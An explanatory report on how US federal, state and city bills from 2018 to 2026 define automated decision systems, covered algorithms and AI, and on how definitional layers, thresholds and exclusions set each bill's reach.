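# How US bills have defined automated decision systems, covered algorithms and frontier models, 2018 to 2026

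## How a definition sets the reach of a US bill

Most US bills on artificial intelligence (AI) open with definitions that determine which systems, companies and decisions the bill governs. Duties such as testing a system for bias or notifying the people it scores apply only to what those definitions cover. Three terms recur in these bills. An automated decision system (ADS) is software whose output makes or informs a decision, usually about a person. Some federal privacy and civil rights bills use "covered algorithm" for a computational process they regulate. A frontier model is a large AI model above a legal threshold, usually set by the amount of computing used to train it. Legislators have not settled on one wording for any of the three.

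*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, counted 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 of them in Congress and the rest in the states and Washington, D.C. Roughly 30 percent of the bills focus on setting up task forces, so the total overstates how much regulation was proposed. About 320 would put consumer-protection duties on the companies that build or use these systems.

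### Why the wording keeps changing

A federal bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. After that it expires, and the next Congress does not take it up, according to the Library of Congress (2020). A sponsor who still wants the law has to introduce it again under a new number and may change the wording, so bills with the same title can contain different definitions. The leading example is the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which sponsors have reintroduced repeatedly since 2019 but Congress has not passed. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any AI bill not enacted by then will also expire.

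State legislators borrow from one another and from templates written by outside groups. Pham and colleagues compared their 1,804 bills with three templates: one that the human resources software company Workday reportedly promoted, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of conservative state legislators. They split each text into sentences and flagged a bill if it had close matches for at least ten of a template's sentences. Twelve bills matched the Lawyers' Committee template, nine Workday's and four the Council's. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which never passed, followed the Lawyers' Committee template almost sentence by sentence but omitted the template's title on data security.

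The ten-sentence test found few matches, at most 25 in 1,804 bills, but it picks up only wholesale copying. A definition is often a single sentence, so the test would miss a bill that copied only its definitions. Copying only definitions seems to be much more common. *AI Policy Defined*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that one definition of AI appears nearly word for word in most state bills.

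State legislators coordinate some of this borrowing. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, worked with an informal group of legislators from other states and told a conference of compliance professionals that "aligning definitions" should make their work easier, according to IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation*. His 2024 bill failed but became the model for Colorado's AI law of that year, Pluribus News reported. By early 2025, MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* had found 11 bills of the same type in seven states. Any bill that copied Colorado's definitions in 2025 used a text that Colorado repealed and reenacted with amendments in May 2026, as the law firm Wiley records in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026).

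### The five layers

*U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a study for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, divides the scope of a typical state bill into five parts: the technology named, its role in a decision, the kinds of decision covered, the persons covered, and the exclusions. The same five parts can be used to analyze federal bills on automated decisions.

The part of a definition that describes the technology can be very broad. In Washington State's SB 5116 of 2021, which never passed, the definition began with "any electronic software, system, or process" (reproduced in Winters, 2022, *What's in a name*). Other drafters write "machine-based system" or "computational process", or list techniques such as machine learning.

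Legislators have found the technology's role in a decision the hardest layer to agree on, and Rice and colleagues set out three common thresholds for it. The lowest covers a system that "facilitates" a human decision. The middle one covers a system that is a "substantial factor", which Colorado's 2024 act explained as output that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the result. The highest covers only a system that is a "controlling factor", a phrase from California's AB 331 of 2023, which did not define it and never passed. Industry and civil rights groups disagree over the thresholds, and the middle one has satisfied neither side. Industry groups object that "facilitate" could cover a calculator or a scheduling tool. Civil rights groups answer that under "controlling factor" a company can avoid coverage by having an employee approve the software's recommendations without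 review.

A bill's reach also depends on which decisions it covers. State bills usually list areas of life, among them education, employment, housing, lending, health care and insurance, and call a decision in one of them a "consequential decision". The actions a bill covers matter as much as the areas it lists. A bill that covers only the "provision or denial" of a loan does not apply to a lender that approves everybody and uses software to set each borrower's interest rate. Colorado's 2024 act added "cost or terms", so it does apply to that lender.

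Bills commonly cover developers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it on people or in a business. Many also set a minimum size, in employees, revenue or records held. Exclusions narrow a bill's reach further. Rice and colleagues sort them into four groups: everyday technologies, activities that another law already governs, small businesses, and work in the public interest such as safety research. Exclusions can be narrower than they look. The Washington bill listed calculators and spreadsheets only as examples of tools that do not "automate, aid, or replace" a decision, so a spreadsheet that an agency used to rank benefit claimants would arguably still have been covered.

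Drafters often put these layers in separate definitions. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff from the Aspen Institute's Aspen Digital program, calls these companion terms and advises readers to treat them as part of the main definition. Pham and colleagues drew the definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 as a network and found three that referred to one another in a circle. Such a circle may need only a small fix, or it may hide a loophole.

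An invented clause shows the layers at work:

> A business with more than 50 employees shall test for bias any software that uses machine learning and is a substantial factor in a decision to hire, promote or dismiss a worker, except software that only schedules interviews.

Suppose a hospital with 4,000 employees uses a trained model to score applicants for nursing jobs, and a recruiter reads the scores and chooses among the applicants. The hospital has to test the model. Each row below changes only one of the five layers.

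| Layer | Original wording | New wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | software that uses machine learning | any computational process | An employer that ranks applicants with a fixed spreadsheet formula comes in |
| Role | is a substantial factor in | makes, without human involvement, | The hospital drops out, because a recruiter chooses |
| Decisions | hire, promote or dismiss a worker | hire, promote, dismiss or schedule a worker | A warehouse whose software only assigns shifts comes in |
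| Persons | a business with more than 50 employees | a business that sells such software | The hospital drops out and its supplier comes in |
| Exclusions | software that only schedules interviews | the same, "or a general-purpose chatbot" | An employer that has a chatbot rank résumés drops out |

A company falls under the clause only if it meets every layer and no exclusion applies. Narrowing any one layer can therefore exempt a company, but widening one doesn't bring in companies that another layer still keeps out. If the clause covered "any computational process" but only decisions made without human involvement, the hospital would still have no duties under it. Comparing a single phrase across two bills can therefore be badly misleading.

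### What a system can do, and what people use it for

Drafters define the systems a bill covers in two main ways. A capability-based definition describes what a system can do, regardless of who runs it or why, while a use-based definition describes what people use it for.

Congress began with capability. Paired House and Senate bills of December 2017 proposed a definition of AI, the Congressional Research Service (2018) noted, but never passed. The first definition to enter federal statute came in August 2018, in section 238(g) of that year's defense authorization act, which Congress named after Senator John S. McCain. Its text, which Cavello and colleagues reprint, has five parts, and meeting any one of them is enough:

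1. a system that works "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or one that learns from experience and improves with data;
2. a system in software, hardware or another form that solves problems calling for "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action";
3. a system "designed to think or act like a human", neural networks included;
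4. a set of techniques, machine learning among them, "designed to approximate a cognitive task";
5. a system "designed to act rationally", such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning and acting.

The list defines AI partly by capability, but its third part depends on what the designer intended and its fourth on technique. Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's chapter on the act, finds the definition broad enough to include basic statistical models and rule-based software, with no test for how much human oversight counts as "significant". That breadth did little harm for the definition's first purpose, since Congress wanted the Department of Defense to coordinate and fund its AI work under a senior official. An office that counts too many projects as AI mostly risks a padded budget, but a company facing penalties would want a more precise definition.

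The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, dropped the comparison with humans. Its definition, now in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2022) for the national AI program, covers a "machine-based system" that, given "human-defined objectives", can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A second sentence describes the system as perceiving an environment, abstracting what it perceives into a model, and using the model to formulate options. Congress took the core of this definition from a 2019 recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly rich countries. Nathan Walker, writing in the same handbook, points out that the definition omits the verb "generate". He thinks it covers generative AI anyway, because prediction underlies generation,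 but the omission leaves room for dispute.

Bills on automated decision systems (ADS) instead define the software by its role in decisions. The 2019 Algorithmic Accountability Act covered a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making, that impacts consumers". Under wording like this, the sophistication of the software hardly matters. Winters, then counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, defends that choice, arguing that a simple system can be as harmful or inaccurate as a complex one. The wording has also been practical to maintain. The OECD revised its definition to cover generated content after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but Cavello and colleagues observe that the ADS wording needed no update.

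*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) compares definitions based on technical approaches, applications and capabilities, and finds that all three meet more of the requirements for a legal definition than the term "AI" alone. It recommends that European drafters, who had combined techniques with high-risk applications, consider adding specific capabilities, which could make the scope more precise. This does little to support the 2018 act's use of "cognition", which is hardly a specific capability.

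Many state bills combine methods of definition. Colorado's 2024 act used an OECD-style description of AI but applied its main duties only to systems that played a part in consequential decisions. The description covered a great deal of software, and the use-based limits excluded most of it from those duties.

### Systems with no fixed purpose

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and has no single intended use, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Several US texts call it a "foundation model". Cavello and colleagues compare earlier AI to a calculator and general-purpose models to a computer, because the more things a system can do, the harder it is for its developer to foresee how other people will use it.

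That creates a problem for a definition based on use. Under the invented clause, an employer with 200 staff that pastes résumés into a chatbot and follows its ranking has to test the software, because it is a substantial factor in hiring. But the employer did not train the model and may know little about how it works. The chatbot's developer has no duty under the clause. Even if the clause covered developers too, it would be hard to say when their duty began, because the model had ranked no one on the day it was released.

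Some dangers also involve no decision about a person. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, singled out models that could help a non-expert make biological weapons or could automate attacks on computer systems. Drafters who wanted to regulate such models themselves went back to defining them by capability or by a stand-in for it, most often the amount of computation used in training.

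### Lineages

Cavello and colleagues group definitions into four lineages, each starting from a common source and branching or changing as drafters reuse it: the 2018 defense act's definition of AI, the OECD's definition of an AI system, the 2019 Algorithmic Accountability Act's definition of an ADS, and the European Union AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. The first two rest mainly on capability and the third on use. "Frontier model" belongs to the fourth lineage, and "covered algorithm" has no lineage of its own in the scheme. The editors warn against treating the four as rivals, since drafters often combine them.

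The idea of layers came from interviews with legislative staff, which showed that bills with quite different aims used the same phrases. Drafters copied whole definitions, which make up the technology layer, but sometimes left out the other layers, the companion terms that had limited those definitions.

The editors think such slips matter more since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, although the editors conclude that it no longer can. If Congress leaves a term vague without giving an agency that authority, a judge now decides what it means.

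The 2018 definition has been used well beyond its original purpose. Congress cited it in the Advancing American AI Act, enacted in 2022, and the White House budget office cited it in an April 2025 memorandum on how civilian agencies should use AI. Walker calls both references mistakes, arguing that the 2020 definition had superseded the older one. But Congress never repealed the 2018 definition, and both remain in federal law.

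## The Algorithmic Accountability Act and its rewrites, 2018 to 2026

Much of the wording in the federal bills on automated decision systems (ADS) goes back to a New York City bill that became law in January 2018 without the mayor's signature. The city council's first draft would have made agencies publish the source code of every ADS they used. City officials objected that this would violate agreements with software vendors, according to Greyerbiehl's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019), and the council settled for a task force to study the systems and recommend how to manage them.

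### New York City's task force

The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018) defines automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" used "to make or assist in making decisions". It includes algorithms derived from machine learning "or other data processing or artificial intelligence techniques". A second term, "agency automated decision system", covers only systems that an agency uses for decisions about rules, policies or actions that "impact the public". The law has no list of important decisions and no exclusions. Instead, the council told a task force to recommend criteria for choosing which agency systems should face new procedures, such as a way for residents to request an explanation of a decision.

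The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019), whose members came from city agencies and outside organizations, still had trouble after 18 months identifying which tools the law covered. It reported that the definition was "difficult to work with as a practical matter". The definition arguably covered some of the work city employees do every day in Microsoft Excel to record and analyze data, as well as tools for routine clerical tasks that nobody had a strong reason to review. The word "decision" was also a problem, because an agency may make a sequence of decisions around one action, and the law did not specify which of them counted.

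The task force did not change the definition. It proposed that a new central office write guidelines to help agencies deal with the most important systems first. The office would consider, for instance, whether a tool analyzes private data or only does basic arithmetic, whether it aids a decision or is used only for exploration, and how large and lasting its effects are. That may work for a city managing its own software, but it would be a poor basis for legal duties on companies, because they could not tell in advance which systems the office would pick.

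Rashida Richardson, a specialist in civil rights and technology law, edited the AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a rival account with its own recommendations. The mayor responded to the official report by creating the post of algorithms officer, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*. Council member Peter Koo introduced a bill to make each city department list its systems every year, and the council enacted an amended version in January 2022.

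### Richardson's two definitions

Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, described the task force's attempt at a definition as a failure and offered two of her own, developed in workshops with other researchers and practitioners. She argued that legislators need both because ADS laws serve different purposes. A law that sets up a task force or orders an inventory should define the systems broadly, since nobody yet knows what agencies are using, while a law that bans systems or requires audits needs a definition with clear limits.

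Her comprehensive definition covers any "tool, software, system, process, function, program, method, model, and/or formula" that uses computation to "automate, analyze, aid, augment, and/or replace" government decisions. It then lists 25 things such a system might do, from predicting and scoring to merging and calculating. The narrow definition covers "systems, software, or processes that use computation to aid or replace government decisions", judgments or policy implementation, and applies only where these affect "opportunities, access, liberties, rights, and/or safety". She wrote both definitions for government but thinks they can also apply to private companies.

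By this standard, New York's broad wording suited its first purpose, an inquiry, but the city still needed a narrower definition for the rules that were supposed to follow. The task force was responsible for supplying that definition as a set of criteria, but it left most of the work to an office that did not yet exist.

Richardson also objects to definitions that list techniques such as "linear regression" or "neural networks", because judges and officials may not understand the terms and the techniques will change. She prefers to define a system by what it does and whom it affects. She tested the narrow definition on teacher evaluation systems and police gang databases, which could otherwise escape scrutiny because they look like ordinary record-keeping.

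### The 2019 bill

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced the first Algorithmic Accountability Act, S. 1108, on April 10, 2019. Ben Winters, in the handbook edited by Cavello and colleagues, traces the bill partly to New York City's approach and to news at the time, such as Amazon's admission that an algorithm it had built produced discriminatory results.

The bill's definition of an ADS clearly borrows from New York City's law. It describes an ADS as a "computational process" and, like the city's law, mentions both machine learning and "other data processing or artificial intelligence techniques". The drafters added statistics to the list, replaced "make or assist in making decisions" with "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making", and added the words "that impacts consumers". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would have enforced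 the bill. The bill also used the term "high-risk" to single out the systems that mattered most, although Winters considers its definition fairly broad.

Law professors Andrew Selbst and Margot Kaminski praised the bill's ambition but found it unclear in key areas. Industry groups called it too broad. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2021. A 2020 California bill, AB 2269, used nearly the same definition, with "persons" in place of "consumers", but it also failed to pass.

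### The 2022 text, phrase by phrase

Wyden, Senator Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a much longer version in February 2022. The Senate bill, S. 3572, also died without a vote on passage. Its definition of an ADS keeps the 2019 list of techniques but changes almost everything else.

| Part of the definition | S. 1108 (2019) | S. 3572 (2022) | Effect on reach |
|---|---|---|---|
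| Technology | "a computational process" | "any system, software, or process" that "uses computation" | Little change, but less room to argue about "process" |
| Role in a decision | "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" | "the result of which serves as a basis for a decision or judgment" | Coverage depends on how people use the output |
| People affected | "that impacts consumers" | No such phrase | Wider, with the limit moved to other definitions |
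| Exclusion | None | "excluding passive computing infrastructure" | Web hosting, networking and similar services drop out |

B Cavello, who wrote the handbook's entry on the 2022 bill, explains the reasons for these changes. Cavello had earlier advised Wyden on algorithmic accountability, according to the online edition of the entries by Winters, Cavello and Richardson.

The new wording for the technology arguably means the same as the old. The drafters worried that a company might escape coverage through a clever reading of "process", and a list of three nouns is harder to evade than a single one. They took inspiration from Richardson's research, and the wording closely resembles the opening of her narrow definition.

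The drafters changed the phrase about the system's role because they thought the 2019 version made software sound human. Software produces results that people or other programs then act on. The new phrase requires only "a basis", so a score can count even if a manager weighs it against other factors. Cavello regards the 2022 definition as, if anything, broader than the old one, though it may be slightly narrower in one respect. A video-call service "facilitates" a hiring panel's decision in the ordinary sense of the word, but the panel doesn't choose a candidate on the basis of anything the service computes.

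The 2019 definition included the phrase "that impacts consumers," which limited its scope but left unclear whether the software or the decision had to affect consumers. The 2022 bill dropped the phrase and covers effects on consumers in related defined terms instead.

The exclusion covers "any intermediary technology that does not influence or determine the outcome of a decision". Its examples include web hosting, domain registration, caching, data storage and cybersecurity. The exclusion removes little that the main definition covers, because the results of a technology that has no influence on an outcome can hardly be a basis for the decision. Cavello calls it an extra precaution, or perhaps a concession to critics who said that the term covered everything. A firm could label a tool that flags suspicious loan applicants "cybersecurity", but the tool would still influence who gets a loan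 and so would arguably remain covered.

### The process around the software

The 2022 bill also widened what companies would have to assess to include any "augmented critical decision process" as well as the software used in it. It defined this new term as any "process, procedure, or other activity" in which someone "employs an automated decision system to make a critical decision".

If a property company buys software that scores prospective tenants, and a clerk rejects everyone who scores below 600, the software is the automated decision system. The process also includes the cutoff, the clerk's instructions and any chance applicants have to correct an error. The cutoff could be indefensible even if the scores were accurate, and a test of the software alone would miss that.

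The drafters had cases like this in mind. Cavello explains that automation can speed up and spread an already harmful practice while making it harder to see who is responsible. The drafters also hoped to cover some early uses of generative AI, since researchers already knew about the technology behind ChatGPT, which came out later that year.

In *US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2022) preferred this approach to the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which regulated "high-risk AI systems". They argued that automation is a matter of degree and that a law about decision processes avoids a dispute over what counts as AI. They also welcomed a requirement to compare a new process with the one it replaces. A lender that replaced loan officers with software, for example, would have to examine how the officers had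 performed as well as report the software's error rate.

A "critical decision" is one with a "legal, material, or similarly significant effect" on a person's life. It must concern "access to or the cost, terms, or availability of" something in a listed area:

- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential utilities, including internet access and transportation
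- family planning, including adoption
- financial services
- health care
- housing and lodging
- legal services

The FTC could add comparable areas by rule. "Consumer" simply means an individual, so a job applicant counts as one.

### Which companies would have duties

Size thresholds narrow the bill further. S. 2892, the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), sets one threshold for companies that use these processes and a much lower one for their suppliers. A company that uses an augmented critical decision process is covered if it meets any of these tests:

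- average annual receipts above $50 million
- an equity value above $250 million
- identifying information on more than a million consumers, households or devices, held in order to develop or deploy such systems

The bill covers a supplier at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value. But the supplier has duties only for an ADS that it developed for use in a large company's critical decisions, or "reasonably expects" a large company to use in them. The bill defines "deploy" to include offering a product for sale or license, so a supplier can deploy software that it never runs.

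Three hypothetical companies, all with few customer records, illustrate who would be covered. A retailer with receipts of $60 million that uses software to rank job applicants would have to assess both the software's effects and its own hiring process. A retailer with receipts of $20 million that uses the same software in the same way would have no duties. The software's supplier, with receipts of $8 million, would be covered because it sells to the first retailer, but it would not be covered if all its customers were as small as the second.

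Because a supplier may not know how big its customers are, the bill would require a large company to tell its suppliers that it is covered. Suppliers would still have to judge how customers are likely to use a product. That is easy for a company that sells software for ranking applicants but hard for one that sells a tool with many uses, and the bill gives no test for when an expectation is reasonable.

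Choosing the FTC as enforcer leaves other gaps. Mökander and colleagues point out that the FTC has no jurisdiction over government agencies, so a county that used software to decide which families to investigate for child neglect would have no duties under the bill. The FTC's general authority also doesn't extend to banks. Mökander and colleagues also found it unclear whether a large company could avoid the bill's requirements by contracting out its decisions to a small one. The bill covers a small firm if a large one substantially owns or controls it, which is not the case for an independent contractor.

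The 2023 bill leaves some of these uncertainties for the FTC to resolve. It directs the agency to define "access to or the cost, terms, or availability of" and allows it to define the listed services more precisely, but does not direct it to define "decision" or "serves as a basis". After the *Loper Bright* ruling, a court would probably make the final decision on what those two terms mean.

### The wording since 2022

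The 2023 bill repeats the 2022 definition of an ADS word for word. Wyden introduced it in September 2023 with 11 cosponsors, and it expired in January 2025. He introduced a new version, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (S. 2164), in June 2025. Its House counterpart is H.R. 5511. The Senate bill keeps the earlier definitions of an ADS and an augmented critical decision process, and the limit on suppliers' duties. Congress has not passed it.

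The Senate text has therefore barely changed since before ChatGPT's release. Mökander and colleagues predicted that the definition would be "future-proof" because it names no specific technology. The sponsors have kept it, which fits that prediction, but its durability is untested because no court or agency has had to apply it.

Other drafters borrowed the 2022 wording. Cavello lists the White House's nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of 2022 and two Senate bills of 2023. Senator Bob Casey's No Robot Bosses Act dealt with employers, and Senator Gary Peters's Transparent Automated Governance Act dealt with federal agencies. Neither bill became law. Drafters could use the definition in such different bills because it no longer mentioned consumers, but each still had to supply new companion terms.

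### Does it cover a spreadsheet?

Critics of broad ADS definitions often complain that they would cover a spreadsheet, and the 2022 definition does. A spreadsheet is software that uses computation, and people base decisions on the results. Spreadsheets are also not among the examples of passive computing infrastructure.

The drafters reply that a spreadsheet deserves scrutiny when someone uses it to make an important decision. In Idaho, for example, the state used an Excel formula to cut Medicaid benefits by 20 or 30 percent for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Drawing on the court case, Richardson recounts that the cuts were unconstitutional and that some people became sicker because of them. A definition limited to machine learning would not have covered the formula.

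The example supports a broad definition better than it supports this bill. A state agency runs Idaho's Medicaid program, so the FTC could not have enforced the bill against it. The bill would have covered a private insurer that used the same formula and had enough revenue.

The critics' best evidence comes from New York City, where a broad definition left officials unsure where to begin. But the city's law had none of the limits that surround the federal definition. Under the 2022 bill, a spreadsheet's user would have duties only if the user were a large company and used it for a critical decision. The bill would therefore impose no duties for an office football pool or a small landlord's rent ledger.

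The definition still covers simple arithmetic. If a large employer has three interviewers grade each candidate out of ten and adds up the grades in a spreadsheet, the total is the result of a computation and serves as a basis for hiring, so the employer would have to carry out an impact assessment. The 2023 bill partly addresses this by requiring the FTC to write guidelines on which systems a company should assess first, which is close to what New York's task force recommended. But the guidelines would only set the order of assessments, not exempt the spreadsheet.

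The other difficulty is that the company selling the spreadsheet program surely knows that some large employers use it to rank applicants. If that knowledge means the company "reasonably expects" such use, it would have to assess a program it didn't design for any particular decision. A court might well reject this reading and hold that the relevant system is the employer's formula, which the seller never saw. The text permits either reading, and the drafters' point about consequential spreadsheets doesn't help choose between them.

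### Describing a process as less automated

Winters, by contrast, worries that the 2019 phrase "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" significantly narrows the definition, because a company could avoid coverage by describing its process as less automated than it is.

The wording of the 2019 bill leaves little room for a company to escape coverage by insisting that its managers make every decision, because the bill covers software that "facilitates" decisions as well as software that "makes" them. The company would have to claim that the software did not help at all. Winters's concern is more serious in practice, because each company would decide for itself whether it was covered, and the FTC might never learn of a system that nobody reported.

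Under the 2022 wording, a company can instead admit that a recruiter saw the score but argue that it was background information and that the recruiter relied on an interview. Whether the score was "a basis" for the decision then depends partly on what the recruiter was thinking. Richardson cites research on automation bias that gives some reason to doubt such claims. People tend to follow a system's recommendation even when there is evidence that it is wrong, especially if they are overworked or new to the task. An investigator could compare the scores with the decisions. If a recruiter rejected 97 of the 100 lowest-scoring applicants and interviewed most of the others, the company would struggle to argue that the scores were only background.

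The bill's underlying weakness is that it never defines "decision". Cavello notes that a lawyer could read the word as either a mental process or an outcome with consequences. The definition of "critical decision" suggests an outcome, since it refers to a decision's effect on a person's life. Cavello still thinks the wording may need to be reconsidered now that AI agents can take a series of actions on a user's behalf.

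### "Make or execute": H.R. 9125

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026* (H.R. 9125, June 2026) has wording that deals with part of this problem. Representative Sara Jacobs of California proposed it as a separate bill, not a new version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It would let federal agencies write rules about software that is likely to contribute to violations of the laws they already enforce. The House referred it to two committees, and it will expire with the current Congress unless it becomes law first.

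It uses the term "algorithmic decision-making system". The definition returns to the "computational process" of 2019, adding that the process is "integrated into software or hardware". It covers a process that people use "to make or execute a decision", as well as one that only assists in making or executing a decision, if it is "capable of altering the outcome".

The word "execute" covers software that carries out a decision someone else has made. Suppose a manager at a utility decides to disconnect every household that is 60 days behind on its bills, and a program finds the accounts and shuts off the power. Under the 2022 wording, the utility could argue that the program was not covered because the manager had already decided and the program's output was not a basis for any decision. H.R. 9125 would cover the program because it carries out the manager's decision.

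The test for software that only assists resembles the one in Colorado's 2024 act. Software is covered if it could have affected the decision, and nobody has to prove that it did. A risk score that a caseworker reads before deciding is covered even if she ignores it, but a program that only prints the rejection letter after she has decided is not. A company therefore gains little by showing that a person had the final say, which makes the loophole that worries Winters harder to use.

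H.R. 9125 also excludes passive computing infrastructure but defines it more strictly. A technology does not count as passive infrastructure if it aids a decision through "evaluations, metrics, or scoring", informs "policy implementation" or collects "data or observations". Richardson used the phrase "policy implementation" in both of her definitions. The bill still gives cybersecurity as an example of passive infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with the stricter definition because most security software collects data.

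H.R. 9125 has no size thresholds or list of critical decisions, and it also leaves "decision" undefined. A spreadsheet would easily meet its definition. But meeting the definition creates no duties until an agency finds, on the evidence, that a particular use is "likely to materially contribute to violations" of a federal law, and writes a rule about that use after public comment. New York's task force also wanted to keep a broad definition and let officials choose the targets later, but H.R. 9125 gives officials a legal standard to meet when they choose. The bill anticipates rules on software that helps run public benefits, and one of these could cover a formula like Idaho's.

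## "Covered algorithm" in privacy and civil rights bills, 2022 to 2026

A second group of federal bills would regulate much of the same software under the name "covered algorithm". In the 2022 privacy bill that brought the term to prominence, it applied only to software that processed personal data. Later civil rights bills use the term without that limit and add wording that can include generative AI. Congress has passed none of these bills.

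### The privacy bills

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (H.R. 8152) came closest to passing. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it and it expired in January 2023. Most of the bill dealt with how companies collect and share personal information, which it called "covered data". It defined a covered algorithm as a fairly complex computational process that makes a decision about covered data or helps a person make one. The definition included ranking and recommending, so it covered algorithms that order social media feeds as well as those that assess loan applications. The bill would have required the largest data companies to assess their riskier algorithms and report to the FTC.

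The bill's algorithm rules covered only algorithms that processed covered data, so they did not apply to the use of data the bill excluded from that category. The bill excluded employee data, including information that employers collect from job applicants for hiring. An employer's résumé-scoring software could therefore fall outside the rules, even though hiring is a standard example of the decisions these bills are meant to regulate.

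Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers published a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act in April 2024. It kept the term "covered algorithm" and the link to personal data. Its description of the technology was closer to Wyden's, covering statistics and other data processing as well as machine learning, and it seems to have set no minimum complexity. The draft would have let people opt out when a company used a covered algorithm for a consequential decision. McMorris Rodgers introduced the bill as H.R. 8818 in June 2024, after its drafters cut the sections on civil rights and algorithms. Civil rights groups objected, the committee cancelled its vote, and the bill expired in January 2025.

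### The AI Civil Rights Act

Three months after those cuts, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts proposed a separate bill on algorithms, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024* (2024). AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2024*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. Markey tried again on December 2, 2025 with S. 3308, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025). Representative Yvette Clarke introduced H.R. 6356, with the same definition, on the same day. LegiScan's *US HB6356*, a page from a bill-tracking service, lists no action on the House bill after its referral to two committees.

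The 2024 and 2025 definitions both cover a "computational process" that is "derived from" machine learning, natural language processing, AI or another computational technique "of similar or greater complexity". The process must also do at least one of four things "with respect to a consequential action".

| Function | 2024 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Creating | "creates or facilitates the creation of a product or information" | Same, but only if the output "is used as an integral part of the consequential action" |
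| Displaying | "promotes, recommends, ranks, or otherwise affects the display or delivery of information" that is "material" to the action | Same, but "material" gives way to "an integral part" |
| Deciding | "makes a decision" | No change |
| Helping | "facilitates human decision making" | No change |

The term "consequential action" keeps this definition from covering nearly all modern software. It means an act "likely to have a material effect on, or to materially contribute to" such things as the cost of something in a listed area, or a person's access to it or eligibility for it. The list includes jobs, housing, credit and health care, as does the list of critical decisions in the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It also includes policing, immigration enforcement, elections, government benefits and any business open to the public, none of which that act's list names.

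In the 2025 version, the sponsors added mortgage lending, insurance claims and school discipline to that list. They removed "support or advocacy for a candidate", which in the 2024 version could have covered a chatbot that drafted campaign speeches. They may have removed the phrase because a rule on software that writes political speech would have invited a First Amendment challenge.

Neither version sets a minimum company size, so a company with three employees that uses a covered algorithm commercially is a deployer with the same basic duties as a national bank.

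### Dropping the personal-data test

The AI Civil Rights Act defines "personal data" but does not use the term in its definition of a covered algorithm. The term matters only in later provisions, such as the requirement that an auditor record which personal data went into a system. Résumé-scoring software is therefore covered even if another rule exempts applicants' data, and employment is the first area the Act lists.

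The change also covers software that uses no information about identifiable people. Suppose a company sells police departments a program that predicts burglaries block by block from counts of past reports. The counts may not identify anyone, so a law limited to personal data might not apply. But the program still affects people who live on the blocks it marks for extra patrols, and both versions of the bill list predictive policing as a consequential action.

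The 2024 and 2025 bills differ on who would have duties over that program. The 2024 bill defines a deployer as any person using a covered algorithm "in or affecting interstate commerce", except individuals acting non-commercially. The 2025 bill instead covers a person who uses one "for a commercial act", meaning an act done for money or something else of value, which hardly describes a police department on patrol. The bill partly makes up for this by extending "developer" to anyone who builds such software "for use by a government entity", so the vendor would have to evaluate the program even if the department did not.

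The 2023 version of Markey's Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act would have required each federal agency that uses, funds or oversees covered algorithms to have an office of civil rights working on the harms those algorithms cause. Congress did not pass it, and a 2026 bill has the same name. The requirement would apply only to federal agencies, so it would not fill the gap for a city police department.

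### "Similar or greater complexity"

The phrase "of similar or greater complexity" sets a minimum, so a process that is too simple isn't a covered algorithm, however much harm it does. S. 2164, the current Algorithmic Accountability Act in the U.S. Senate, has no such minimum and expressly includes processes derived from "statistics".

The AI Civil Rights Act doesn't say how to measure complexity or which technique is the benchmark. Machine learning ranges from fitting a straight line to data to training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. If the benchmark is the simplest method, the complexity requirement excludes little beyond basic arithmetic and fixed rules. A company defending a lawsuit would argue for a more complex benchmark. The bill lets the FTC, the states and private plaintiffs enforce it, so many different judges could decide the question.

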